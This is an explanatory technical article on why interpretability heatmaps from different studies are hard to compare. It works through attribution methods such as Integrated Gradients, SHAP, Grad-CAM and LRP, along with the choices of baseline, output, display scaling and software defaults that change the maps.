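# Why attribution and activation heatmaps from different interpretability studies are hard to compare, and what reporting would help

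## What the maps show and what it takes to compare them

Interpretability research studies how trained AI models, mainly neural networks, arrive at their outputs. Its results often appear as heatmaps, which display arrays of numbers as colours. In an attribution map, each number is a score for how much one part of the input, or one component of the model, contributed to a chosen output. In an activation map, each number measures how strongly one internal unit of the network responded at one position of the input. Heatmaps from different papers are hard to compare because researchers make many choices in producing a figure from a model, and different teams choose differently.

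In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) gave a photograph of a cat and a dog to an image classifier, a network that scores each label in a fixed set. They made two attribution maps, changing only the chosen output. The map for the label "tiger cat" highlighted the cat, and the map for "boxer" highlighted the dog.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, did something similar with words. Their network predicts what type of answer a question calls for. They coloured each word by its score, using red if it pushed towards the prediction, blue if it pushed against it, and grey if it had no effect. The scores largely matched rules that people already use, such as "how many" indicating a number. They also revealed an unwanted correlation. In a question about the basketball player Charles Oakley, the word "charles" pushed the prediction towards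 a yes/no answer. Pixels and words are the input features here, the parts of the input that receive scores.

### Where the scores come from

The simplest attribution map is the gradient map. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) computed the derivative of the class score with respect to every pixel value, which measures how fast the score would change if the pixel changed very slightly. A pixel in a colour image has three derivatives, one per colour channel, so they kept the largest absolute value. They then averaged the maps from ten cropped and reflected versions of the image.

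A gradient describes only the slope at the input, which can be misleading. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives the function f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x) as an example. The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to about 0.993 at x = 1, but the slope at x = 1 is only about 0.034, so a gradient map would mark the feature as nearly irrelevant.

Integrated Gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, collects slopes along a whole path. The path runs in a straight line from a baseline x′, a reference input such as a black image, to the actual input x. The point a fraction α of the way along is p(α) = x′ + α(x − x′). For a network with output F, whose slope with respect to input feature i is ∂_iF, that feature gets the score

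$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \partial_i F\big(p(\alpha)\big)\, d\alpha$$

and the scores add up to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x')$$

The second equation follows from the chain rule. As α goes from 0 to 1, F changes at a rate equal to the sum, over all features, of (x_i − x′_i) times F's slope along that feature. Integrating this rate gives the total change in F. In the one-feature example, with baseline 0, the feature gets the full 0.993. A computer approximates the integral with a sum over points on the line. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points were enough to come within 5% of the integral, and they recommend checking the total each time. A different baseline generally gives different scores.

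SHAP scores also have a fixed total, which is the difference between the model's actual prediction and its expected prediction when no input feature is known. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based SHAP on Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. The calculation starts from the expected prediction, reveals the features one at a time, and credits each with the resulting change in the expected prediction. Because the credit depends on the order, SHAP averages over all possible orders. With many features there are too many orders to try, so software usually estimates the average.

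Grad-CAM stops short of the pixels. A convolutional network passes small filters over the image, and each filter k in a layer yields a coarse grid of responses, A^k. Selvaraju and colleagues take the last such layer and average the gradient of the score for class c over each grid, which gives a weight α_k^c. The map is the weighted sum of the grids with negative values set to zero (the operation called ReLU):

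$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

Grad-CAM drops negative values to keep only evidence in favour of the class. In two of the paper's networks, the resulting map has just 14 × 14 cells, so it must be enlarged to cover a photograph. Its values do not add up to any change in the network's output.

An activation map does not depend on a chosen output. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) recorded each unit's grid of responses to every image in a large labelled collection. To mark where a unit responds, they enlarged its grid to image size and kept only the positions where the response was in the unit's top 0.5% across the whole collection. Their maps show, for example, that one unit in a network that classifies places responds to table lamps, but not that this response affects the network's answer. To show that, researchers have to intervene, for instance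 by activation patching, which replaces the activation with its value from another input and measures how the output changes.

### From the model to the figure

Whatever the method, a map passes through much the same stages on its way to the page:

1. The researchers choose a method and an output to explain, or a unit to watch.
2. They compute the scores, which means settling on a baseline, a number of samples and the like.
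3. They apply a display transform, which covers everything done to the scores before colouring: taking absolute values, summing over colour channels, scaling, clipping, smoothing.
4. They turn the transformed numbers into colours, often as a layer over the input.
5. Sometimes they go further and cut the map at a threshold, score it with a metric, or sort many maps into clusters.

Studies share no standard display transform. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), a benchmark of attribution methods on image networks, takes absolute values and scales every map to run from 0 to 1. It does this scaling before computing any metric, so the transform affects its reported results as well as its pictures. *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (2026) keeps the signs, showing positive values in red and negative values in blue, with a colour range symmetric about zero. *Expresso-AI*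 (2026), which applies attribution to videos for diagnosing depression, scales each clip as a whole and lets 2% of the values fall outside the range. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) removes negative values from its Grad-CAM maps, enlarges the maps and rescales each to a fixed sum.

Conventions can change even within one paper. For photographs of objects, Sundararajan and colleagues brighten or darken the image's own pixels according to their scores. For a retinal scan, they lay the scores over a grey image, with green for positive and red for negative. When they colour the words of a question, red means positive. In the opening figure of *Grad-CAM*, red marks evidence for the class in some panels and blue marks it in others. Both papers explain this, but someone who copies a panel into a slide loses the explanation.

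### Rank correlation and overlap

Two measures of agreement between maps come up constantly in this literature. Suppose two methods score the five words of the question "how many teams played here", with these invented results:

| Word | Score in map A | Rank in A | Score in map B | Rank in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| how | 0.40 | 1 | 12 | 2 |
| many | 0.30 | 2 | 20 | 1 |
| teams | 0.10 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
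| played | 0.02 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| here | 0.05 | 4 | 7 | 3 |

Spearman's rank correlation compares the ranks and ignores the scores, so the far larger numbers in map B don't affect it. With n elements, no ties, and d the difference between an element's two ranks, it equals 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)). Four of the words differ by one rank and "played" has the same rank in both maps, so Σd² is 4 and the correlation is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. A value of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation, and −1 means the reverse order.

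The Jaccard index, which papers on images usually call intersection over union (IoU), measures the overlap between two sets. It divides the number of elements they share by the number that appear in at least one of them. The top three words are "how", "many" and "teams" in map A, and "many", "how" and "here" in map B. The maps share two of four distinct words, so the overlap is 0.5. Some authors divide by the size of the list instead, which gives two thirds here. If each list stopped at two words, the overlap would be 1. Readers can therefore learn little from a report of "agreement" between two maps unless they know the measure and the cut-off.

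### Pictures, numbers and conclusions

A reader with two papers may want to compare their pictures, the numbers behind them, or the conclusions that the researchers drew.

Visual appearance is the weakest basis for comparing maps. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of a trained image network, the numbers it had learned, with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and redrew the maps as they went. For Integrated Gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after they had randomised several blocks of layers, so a viewer could easily have mistaken the maps of a largely randomised network for those of a working one. The rank correlation between the original and new scores stayed high when they took absolute values first, but when they kept the signs, it fell to zero almost as soon as they had randomised the top layers.

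*Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026), which examines heatmaps for detectors of AI-generated images, notes that applied papers typically show a few maps as illustration. These papers often give readers little other evidence. A few examples aren't enough to distinguish an informative map from a spatial prior, which is a tendency to mark the same area whatever the image contains.

The numbers carry more information, but they often come in different units. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who use attribution methods at work, and 24 said that values from different methods are not directly comparable. LIME, for example, returns the coefficients of a simple linear model fitted around one input, while SHAP returns shares of a prediction. Numbers from a single method can have a definite meaning. Sundararajan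 and colleagues could report that bonded pairs of atoms in one molecule accounted for 46% of a prediction score because Integrated Gradients scores add up to a known total. Rescaling the scores loses that total. Adebayo and colleagues, who rescaled all their maps to run between −1 and 1, acknowledge that one usually cannot see afterwards that the scores add up this way, but they argue that this does not affect how people perceive the pictures.

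The interviewees wanted the conclusions to match. Twenty-one called the set of top features the most critical information, 19 looked at whether a feature counted for or against the prediction, and 18 looked at the order of the top features. They often did not get that consistency. Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on four datasets, and Sarpong and Commey reported a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction.

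Changing the attribution method used to make heatmaps can sometimes change a study's scores without changing its conclusion. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) scores six vision models by how well people's clicks on an image land on the regions that a heatmap marks. Replacing the attribution method lowered the scores, from 0.803 to 0.692 for one model and from 0.860 to 0.738 for another. The ranking of the six models stayed largely the same, with a rank correlation of 0.714. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because with only six models, unrelated rankings would agree or disagree this strongly about one time in nine (p = .111).

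### Two causes of mismatch

When two maps of the same input don't match, the studies may have displayed the same quantity differently, or they may have measured different quantities.

Readers can correct for a difference in display if they have the raw scores. Adebayo and colleagues drew their maps both in absolute values and with separate colours for positive and negative values, and anyone with the scores could do the same. Nobody can recover the signs from the absolute-value picture alone. Display and measurement are also harder to separate than the list of stages suggests. The published definition of Grad-CAM includes removing negative values, and that of Simonyan and colleagues' gradient map includes taking absolute values, though both steps look like display choices.

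Redrawing heatmaps cannot remove differences in what the studies measured. *Saliency Maps*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's online textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning*, includes an image of a dog sitting by a book that a network labels "greyhound" with a probability of 35%. The gradient map highlights the dog and some areas around the book, while Grad-CAM highlights only the book area. The chapter concludes that there is no ground truth for deciding which map is right.

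An example from Sundararajan and colleagues shows how two methods can differ without either making an error. The function is min(x₁, x₂), the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3), so the output rises from 0 to 1. Along the straight line from baseline to input, x₁ is the smaller value, so Integrated Gradients gives it all the credit, for scores of (1, 0). The Shapley calculation raises one input at a time. Raising the first leaves the minimum at 0, and raising the second brings it to 1, so whichever input comes second gets the credit. Averaged over both orders, the scores are (½, ½). Both sets of scores add up to 1, and Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either somewhat subjective.

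Sarpong and Commey conclude from cases like this that a disagreement between two methods is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share a baseline, a path, a way of perturbing the input and a definition of an absent feature. Otherwise, they argue, it reflects the researchers' choices. This goes slightly too far. The two calculations for min(x₁, x₂) share a baseline but take different paths from it, and they would agree on any function that is a sum of one term in x₁ and another in x₂. Their disagreement therefore shows that the function's inputs interact, but it gives no reason to call either map wrong.

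Sarpong and Commey propose a short protocol. The researcher first checks that both methods explain the same output and score the same kind of input feature, then compares the baselines and the definitions of absence, and then measures each method's approximation error against a run that uses more compute. The researcher should report a real disagreement between the methods only if all of these checks pass. Because the protocol works on scores, a reader with two printed heatmaps must first recover the scores from the display, and cannot begin if the papers do not specify which output each heatmap explains.

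## Choices that change the scores themselves

A caption that reads "Integrated Gradients" or "SHAP" leaves much of the calculation open. Sarpong and Commey sort the open parts into five choices:

| Choice | Question it settles | Methods that depend on it |
|---|---|---|
| Value function | What does it mean for a feature to be absent? | SHAP |
| Reference (baseline) | What is the input compared with? | Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT |
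| Path | By what route does the baseline turn into the input? | Integrated Gradients and its variants |
| Perturbation distribution | Which altered inputs count as nearby? | LIME, occlusion |
| Conservation rule | How does the output pass back through the layers? | LRP, DeepLIFT |

Occlusion covers part of the input and records how the output changes. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and DeepLIFT pass the output back through the network one layer at a time, dividing it among the units of each layer.

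Researchers also choose which output to explain, what counts as an input feature, and often a layer, a sample budget and a random seed.

### The output, the input features and the layer

An image classifier computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. Researchers can explain either a logit or a probability, and the results differ because a probability also depends on the logits of the other classes. If a patch of striped fur raises the logits for "tiger cat" and "lynx" equally, an explanation of the tiger-cat logit will credit the patch, even though the patch doesn't make "tiger cat" more likely relative to "lynx".

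For Grad-CAM, the two maps have an exact relationship. Write E_c^pre for the map of class c's logit and E_c^post for the map of its probability p_c, both before negative values are set to zero. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) proves that

$$E_c^{\text{post}} = p_c \sum_{k \neq c} p_k \,(E_c^{\text{pre}} - E_k^{\text{pre}})$$

Suppose two classes have probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. In a cell where both logit maps equal 2, the probability map is 0. In a cell where the target's logit map is 1 and the other class's is 3, the probability map is 0.9 × 0.1 × (1 − 3) = −0.18, which Grad-CAM then sets to zero, even though the target's logit map is positive there and so shows the cell as evidence for the class.

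Scores computed from probabilities also shrink as the model becomes more confident. The formula's multiplier is 0.09 here but falls to 0.0099 when the model is 99% sure, so the size of the scores can't be compared between images.

Most methods use logits, but *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* favours probabilities because a logit map can highlight regions that belong to other classes. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) also favours probabilities, arguing from how networks learn that anyone who treats the logits as the intended output should also train the network on targets for the logits. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) adds that two networks can give identical probabilities but different logit-based heatmaps.

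The choice of output also affects comparisons between attribution methods. In *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) trained networks to respond to a planted trigger, so they knew which pixels controlled the prediction. They treat the choice of output as a confounding factor in such benchmarks, and they used the same set-up for every method they ranked.

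Some researchers explain the loss, the measure of error that training reduces, rather than the model's output. A word that pushes a film-review classifier towards "positive" gets a positive score if the output is the probability of "positive", but it increases the loss if the review is actually negative. SAGE, a relative of SHAP, uses the loss to credit features for a model's overall performance.

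Even the same kind of output can have different scales in different models. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) applies SHAP to a logistic regression and a small neural network. It requires all methods applied to the same model to explain the same output, and it does not compare the size of the scores between the two models.

Scores also depend on how researchers group the input features. Suppose a language model reads "unwatchable" in a film review as three word pieces, each with a score of −0.2, and "dull" as one piece with a score of −0.4. The most negative piece is "dull". If the researcher adds up the pieces of each word, "unwatchable" is the most negative word at −0.6, but if the researcher averages them, "dull" is. Researchers face the same choice when they score regions of an image. XRAI, a variant of Integrated Gradients, averages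 the pixel scores in each region, so its results depend on how the software divided the image.

Grad-CAM and similar methods also require a choice of layer. LayerCAM, a later variant, combines several layers to get finer detail than Grad-CAM gets from the last one. Two maps of the same photograph may therefore reflect different stages of the network.

### Baseline and path

Sarpong and Commey show the effect of the baseline with the function f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ and the input (1, 1), where the output is 1. With the baseline (0, 0), the straight line to the input consists of the points (α, α). The slope of f along x₁ is x₂, which equals α on this line, so

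$$\mathrm{IG}_1 = (1 - 0)\int_0^1 \alpha \, d\alpha = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

By symmetry, x₂ also gets ½. With the baseline (1, 0), the line consists of the points (1, α). Since x₁ never changes, the factor (x₁ − x′₁) is zero and x₁ gets 0. The slope along x₂ is x₁, which is 1 throughout, so x₂ gets the full 1.

For the same model and prediction, the scores are (½, ½) with one baseline and (0, 1) with the other. Both pairs correctly sum to 1, since f is 0 at both baselines.

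Changing the path can have the same effect. If the path starts again from (0, 0) but raises x₁ to 1 before raising x₂, the output stays at 0 while x₁ rises and increases to 1 while x₂ rises, so the scores are again (0, 1). A reader can't tell from these scores whether the researcher changed the baseline or the path. Checking their total doesn't help, because it depends only on the two endpoints.

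Because of the factor (x_i − x′_i), a black baseline gives every black pixel in an image a score of zero, however much the model relies on it. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (Geiger, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) gives a medical example from manometry, which records pressure in the oesophagus. Disease can show up there as missing pressure, recorded as low values, so a black baseline resembles the diseased region and suppresses its scores.

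They compared baselines on manometry recordings, chest X-rays and brain MRI scans. Every test image showed a disease and came with a mask marking its location. Besides the usual baselines, they tried a healthy version of the same image, which they produced with one of two generative models, a diffusion model or a variational autoencoder (VAE). The table gives the share of the total attribution that fell outside the mask:

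| Baseline | Manometry | Chest X-ray | Brain MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| White | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Blurred copy of the input | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| Random noise | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| 50 training images, scores averaged | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Generated healthy image (diffusion) | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Generated healthy image (VAE) | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.61 |

A generated healthy image did best on all three datasets. Among the usual baselines, the averaged training images did best on manometry, the blurred copy on X-rays and black on brain scans. By this measure, the brain scans are an exception to Sarpong and Commey's advice that a black baseline is almost always wrong for images and that a blurred or mean image suits them better.

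The measure has a weakness, though, because the mask marks where the disease is, and the model may be using other parts of the image. Geiger and colleagues tried to test this by replacing pixels in order of their scores and measuring how quickly the model's confidence fell. As a check, they included a map restricted to the mask, which should have made the confidence fall quickly but did not on any of the datasets. They could not tell whether the model used information outside the mask or simply reacted to images unlike those in its training data. Their study is therefore good evidence that the baseline changes the scores a lot, but much weaker evidence about which baseline best shows what the model does.

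The integration path mattered far less in the same experiments. Guided Integrated Gradients, which adapts the path to the model, matched ordinary Integrated Gradients with a black baseline to two decimal places on every average that Geiger and colleagues report. Individual maps may still have differed.

Sarpong and Commey cite experiments by Sturmfels and colleagues in which a zero baseline and a mean baseline could give most features scores of opposite sign. They consider this dependence on the baseline a problem only when researchers fail to state the baseline or present one answer as the only possible one.

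### What stands in for an absent feature

SHAP needs the model's expected prediction when only some features are known. The interventional version fills in the unknown features with values from other rows of data, regardless of the known values. The conditional version uses only values that fit the known ones. The two versions agree if the features are independent, which real features seldom are.

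Interventional and conditional Shapley values can differ even for a simple model. Suppose a model returns x₁ and ignores x₂, but in the data the two are always equal, half the time 0 and half the time 1. For the input (1, 1), the prediction is 1 and the expected prediction is ½, so the features share a credit of ½. The interventional version gives all of it to x₁. In the conditional version, learning that x₂ is 1 reveals that x₁ is also 1, so whichever feature is added first gets all the credit. Averaged over both orders, each feature gets ¼, even though the model never uses x₂.

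Researchers disagree about which version to prefer. According to Sarpong and Commey, Janzing and colleagues recommend the interventional version for almost all uses, because the conditional one confuses association with causation. Aas and colleagues object that the interventional version tests the model on combinations of feature values that never appear in the data. Both objections apply to the small case: the conditional version credits a feature that the model ignores, and the interventional version evaluates the model on the input (1, 0), which never occurs. TreeSHAP, an exact algorithm for models built from decision trees, offers both versions, so naming it does not specify which quantity the scores represent.

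Occlusion requires choosing the size of the covering patch, and that choice can change the map. Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, slid patches over a picture of a tennis ball on a black background. When the ball was 84 pixels wide, patches 5, 17 and 29 pixels wide all produced blank maps, because no single patch hid enough of the ball to change the prediction. When they shrank the ball to 19 pixels, the highlighted area grew with the patch and ended up larger than the ball.

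### Settings, sample budgets and reruns

*SAM* was the first systematic study of how such settings affect attribution maps. Bansal and colleagues tested seven methods on 1,735 photographs that four image classifiers all labelled correctly. Two of the classifiers were ordinary networks, and the other two were versions trained to withstand small changes to the pixels.

Changing the size of the occlusion patch by one pixel left the maps nearly identical, but the error in locating the object varied by about 10% of its average for the ordinary networks. LIME, which hides random sets of image segments, often gave a different map when Bansal and colleagues changed only the random seed.

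Bansal and colleagues also compared how different settings affect the Insertion score, which measures how quickly a prediction recovers as the highest-scoring pixels are added back to a blank image. Changing LIME's number of segments made this score vary 130.5 times as much as changing its seed did. This ratio understates the seed's effect on individual maps, because they averaged the score over all the photographs before measuring the variation, and random differences between maps largely cancel out when averaged.

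Smoothing can also make different models look more alike. SmoothGrad averages the gradient maps of many noisy copies of an image. As Bansal and colleagues increased the number of copies, an ordinary network's map became up to 1.4 times as similar to the plain gradient map of one of the two networks trained for robustness. Two studies that use different numbers of copies could therefore report different similarity for the same pair of models.

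Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, reran SHAP on four datasets about people's income, credit and health. They kept the trained model and the person fixed, drew the background rows, which supply values for absent features, five times with different seeds, and compared all ten pairs of runs. Each draw had 100 rows, a number the official SHAP tutorials often use.

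In one pair of runs explaining the same loan refusal, the first ranked credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration highest, while the second ranked savings, checking account status and credit history highest. An applicant who wanted to know what to change would get entirely different advice from the two runs.

How common this looks depends on the measure. Measured by the distance between score lists, almost no pair of runs differed by more than a random reference that Hwang and colleagues had set. But for one type of neural network, the sets of top three features differed by more than the random reference in 24% to 49% of comparisons, depending on the dataset. On Give Me Some Credit, a set of 45,000 loan records, even the top feature differed in 42.9% of pairs, but on the two smallest datasets the same feature ranked first in about 96–97% of runs.

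The measures probably differ because the scores are close. If two features score 0.051 and 0.050, a tiny shift can reverse their order. Some of the variation may also come from SHAP's sampling of feature combinations rather than from the background rows, because Hwang and colleagues could not fully control the seed for that step.

Summarising the background data with k-means, which sorts the rows into clusters and replaces each cluster with one representative, makes reruns hardly differ but can move the scores away from those computed with the full training data. On Give Me Some Credit, the average distance from the full-data scores computed by Hwang and colleagues was 0.026 to 0.051 with k-means, compared with 0.006 to 0.010 with random rows. For a decision tree, 89% of the top-three comparisons with the full-data scores exceeded the random reference with k-means, compared with 6% with random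 rows.

Hwang and colleagues stop short of calling this an error. A summarised background defines a different value function, so the k-means scores may be accurate for that function. A study that reports the same SHAP scores from five seeds has shown only that its procedure is repeatable. A second study that draws its background rows at random could get different scores even if both were done carefully.

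Researchers may also use fewer background rows than they think. According to *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, the shap software library silently draws 100 rows from a larger background, without a fixed seed, unless the user overrides the setting. A researcher who supplies 5,000 rows may therefore report 5,000 when the library used only 100.

### One method name, several calculations

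Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) can use different rules that produce different scores, and a paper could call any of the results LRP. Suppose a unit receives contributions of 3 and −1 from two inputs, for a total of 2, and LRP has to pass a relevance of 2 back to them. The simple rule divides it in proportion to the contributions, so the inputs get 3 and −1. The α-β rule handles positive and negative contributions separately, weighting the positive ones by α and the negative ones by β, where α + β = 1. With α = 2 and β = −1, the inputs get 4 and −2. With α = 1 and β = 0, they get 2 and 0. The scores add up to 2 in all three cases.

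A deep network may need several rules at once. *Software for Dataset-wide XAI* (Anders, Neumann and colleagues, 2021) presents Zennit, a package that assigns rules by layer type. One of its ready-made combinations uses one rule for the first convolutional layer, another for the other convolutional layers and a third for fully connected layers.

Zennit can also rewrite the network before it applies the rules, a step called canonisation. Many networks contain batch normalisation, a layer that rescales and shifts the values passing through it. Zennit can merge this layer into its neighbour without changing any prediction, but the LRP scores may change. For example, if batch normalisation adds 2 to the earlier contributions of 3 and −1, the output is 4. Suppose the rule uses α = 1 and β = 0 and counts the shift as a contribution. If batch normalisation stays separate, half of the 4 goes to the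 shift and the first input gets the other 2. After merging, the positive contributions are 3 and 2, so the first input gets three fifths of 4, which is 2.4. Anders and colleagues favour canonisation, citing evidence that it improves the maps. Readers can't reproduce a study's scores without knowing whether it used canonisation.

In *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight*, Koenen and Wright (2023) examined how much packages differ when they are supposed to do the same thing. They compared their own package, innsight, with captum, zennit, innvestigate, deeplift and shap. They built 1,600 small networks from 32 designs, gave each network 16 random inputs, and treated average differences of up to 10⁻⁶ as rounding error.

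Most results agreed within that limit, including those for plain gradients. The larger differences mostly had identifiable causes:

- For Integrated Gradients, deeplift takes the slope at the middle of each step along the path, while innsight takes it at the end.
- For DeepSHAP, a fast approximation of SHAP for neural networks, shap treats max-pooling layers differently from innsight and captum.
- For the α-β rule of LRP, innvestigate has its own way of splitting a layer's bias, the constant it adds, into positive and negative parts.

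The first of these can matter. In the earlier example f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x), the exact score at x = 1 is 0.993. With 50 steps, taking the slope at the end of each step gives 0.944, and taking it in the middle gives 0.993. With 25 steps, the scores are 0.897 and 0.992. *Explaining the Model, Protecting Your Data* (2024) reports using 25 steps in its experiments to save time, instead of captum's default of 50.

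Koenen and Wright's results are reassuring about the code, but their networks were small and untrained, and they adjusted some settings to make the packages match. Most users accept the defaults. *Feature salience* (2026) uses captum's defaults for four methods and Zennit's defaults of α = 2 and β = −1 for the α-β rule. Because it names the packages and gives these details, readers can look up the other settings.

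Defaults and shortcuts can turn one method into another. Gradient SHAP, as Sarpong and Commey define it, averages Integrated Gradients scores over many baselines drawn from the data. *Feature salience* uses a single baseline of zeros, and *Explaining the Model, Protecting Your Data* draws its baselines from random noise with a standard deviation of 0.001, which is close to zero. With a single baseline, the formula reduces to a randomly sampled version of Integrated Gradients. Agreement between the two methods in such a study would be weak evidence about the model.

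### When a disagreement is informative

Data scientists often see these differences without knowing what causes them. Krishna and colleagues named this the disagreement problem. Of the 25 data scientists they interviewed, 22 almost always use several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. In a separate online study, 24 data scientists looked at pairs of conflicting explanations. In 86% of their responses, they either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know how to resolve the conflict.

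Krishna and colleagues propose six measures of agreement, which can produce very different scores for the same two maps. The two maps of the five-word question had a rank correlation of 0.8 and shared two of their top three words. Their rank agreement, which counts only shared words that hold the same position in both top-three lists, is 0 because "how" and "many" swap places.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different attribution methods give similar results. This may suit a company building a new model, but it doesn't help compare published maps, because it removes the disagreement by changing the model.

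Sarpong and Commey reply that many reported disagreements are no surprise. A gradient map and a SHAP map measure different things, so it would be strange if they matched. Their protocol, introduced earlier, lets a researcher report a real disagreement only after three checks, and the cases above show what each would catch:

1. Same output and input features: a logit map and a probability map fail at this point.
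2. Same value function and baseline: the two pairs of scores for x₁x₂ fail here.
3. Small approximation error: on Give Me Some Credit, two runs of SHAP alone often named different top features, so a different top feature from another method would prove little.

The protocol is looser than Sarpong and Commey's own condition for an informative disagreement, which also requires a shared path and a shared perturbation distribution. In the earlier min(x₁, x₂) example, Integrated Gradients and the Shapley calculation would pass all the protocol's checks and still disagree. That disagreement reveals something about the function, so the protocol seems more useful than the stricter condition. Two methods that share every choice compute the same quantity, so they can disagree only because of sampling errors or bugs.

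Neither of them helps a data scientist who needs one list of reasons for a refused loan. To produce that list, someone has to decide which question it should answer, for example whether to compare the applicant with the average customer or with customers whose loans were approved.

Researchers can also avoid comparing scores between methods. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) trains models repeatedly and explains them with both SHAP and LIME. It compares scores only within each method, keeping the background data and preprocessing fixed, and then tests whether the two methods show the same structure among the models. Separate research teams could do the same with a shared set of models, without needing a common unit for their scores.

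## Sign, scaling and clipping before the map is drawn

Two teams can produce different heatmaps from identical attribution scores if they process the scores differently before plotting them. For a colour photograph, an attribution method usually returns three scores per pixel, one for each colour channel. The scores can be positive or negative, and a few may be far larger than the rest. A colour map takes a single number per pixel within a fixed range, so researchers apply a display transform first.

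### The steps and their formulas

Write a_{p,c} for the score of pixel p in channel c. A common first step is to add up the channels:

$$s_p = \sum_c a_{p,c}$$

There are other ways to combine them. Tětková, Dreier and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation*, applied attribution methods to a network that detects disease and damage in barley grains, and they list four alternatives to the sum. For a pixel with scores of 4, −5 and 1, the five rules give:

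| Rule | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 4 − 5 + 1 | 0 |
| Mean | (4 − 5 + 1)/3 | 0 |
| Maximum | largest of 4, −5 and 1 | 4 |
| Largest absolute value | largest of 4, 5 and 1 | 5 |
| Root mean square | √((16 + 25 + 1)/3) | 3.7 |

The same pixel can end up blank or among the brightest in the map. The last two rules also discard the sign.

Researchers then choose whether to keep negative scores, take the absolute value |s_p|, or set them to zero with max(s_p, 0). The order of the steps can change the result. For this pixel, taking the absolute value after adding the channels gives 0, but taking absolute values before adding gives 10.

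Min-max scaling stretches the scores so that the smallest becomes 0 and the largest becomes 1:

$$m_p = \frac{s_p - \min s}{\max s - \min s}$$

If scores run from −20 to 80, min-max scaling to the range 0 to 1 moves a score of zero to 0.2. A colour map with its neutral midpoint at 0.5 then no longer shows zero as neutral. Dividing every score by the largest absolute value instead keeps zero at zero.

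Both kinds of scaling let one extreme pixel set the range. Percentile clipping uses a lower limit t instead, such as the 99th percentile, the value that 99% of the pixels do not exceed. For scores without negative values,

$$m_p = \frac{\min(s_p,\, t)}{t}$$

Smoothing replaces each score with a weighted average of the scores around it. With Gaussian weights, the formula is

$$\tilde{s}_p = \frac{\sum_q w_{pq}\, s_q}{\sum_q w_{pq}}, \qquad w_{pq} = e^{-d_{pq}^2/(2\sigma^2)}$$

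where d_{pq} is the distance between pixels p and q. A larger σ gives a blurrier map.

### Three scalings of one map

Suppose a map has 1,000 pixels, of which 900 score 1, 95 score 10 and 5 score 100. Three reasonable scalings give these results:

| Scaling | 900 pixels at 1 | 95 pixels at 10 | 5 pixels at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min-max | 0 | 0.09 | 1 |
| Captum's default | 0.01 | 0.10 | 1 |
| Clipping at the 99th percentile of pixels | 0.10 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

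Either of the first two produces five bright dots on an almost blank background. The third shows 100 pixels at full brightness, which hides the tenfold difference between the top two groups.

Captum, Meta's software library for computing and drawing attributions, has a setting called outlier_perc with a default of 2. A reader might expect it to clip the top 2% of pixels, which would set the limit for this map at 10 and show the middle group at full brightness.

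The code instead adds up the scores across channels, then takes absolute values unless the user chooses another option. It sorts the results from smallest to largest and adds them until the running total reaches 98% of the whole. The value at that point becomes the limit. The code divides every score by this limit and sets anything above 1 to 1.

The scores in the example add up to 2,350, and 98% of that is 2,303. The 995 lower pixels contribute 1,850, and four of the five top pixels bring the running total to 2,250. Only the last pixel takes it past 2,303, so the limit is 100 and the code clips nothing. The 2% is a share of the total attribution, as the documentation states. A user would have to set outlier_perc to about 22 to bring the limit down to 10.

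The number of pixels this rule clips depends on how the scores are distributed. If the scores are spread evenly between zero and the maximum, about 1% of the pixels hold the top 2% of the attribution, but if a few pixels dominate, far fewer do. The default therefore clips the fewest pixels in the maps where extreme values use up most of the colour range.

### Limits from one image or from a whole set

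All three scalings set their limits separately for each map, so the strongest pixel in every picture gets the same colour, however weak it is. Captum issues a warning when the limit falls below 0.00001, because the picture may then mislead, but the warning does not appear in the figure.

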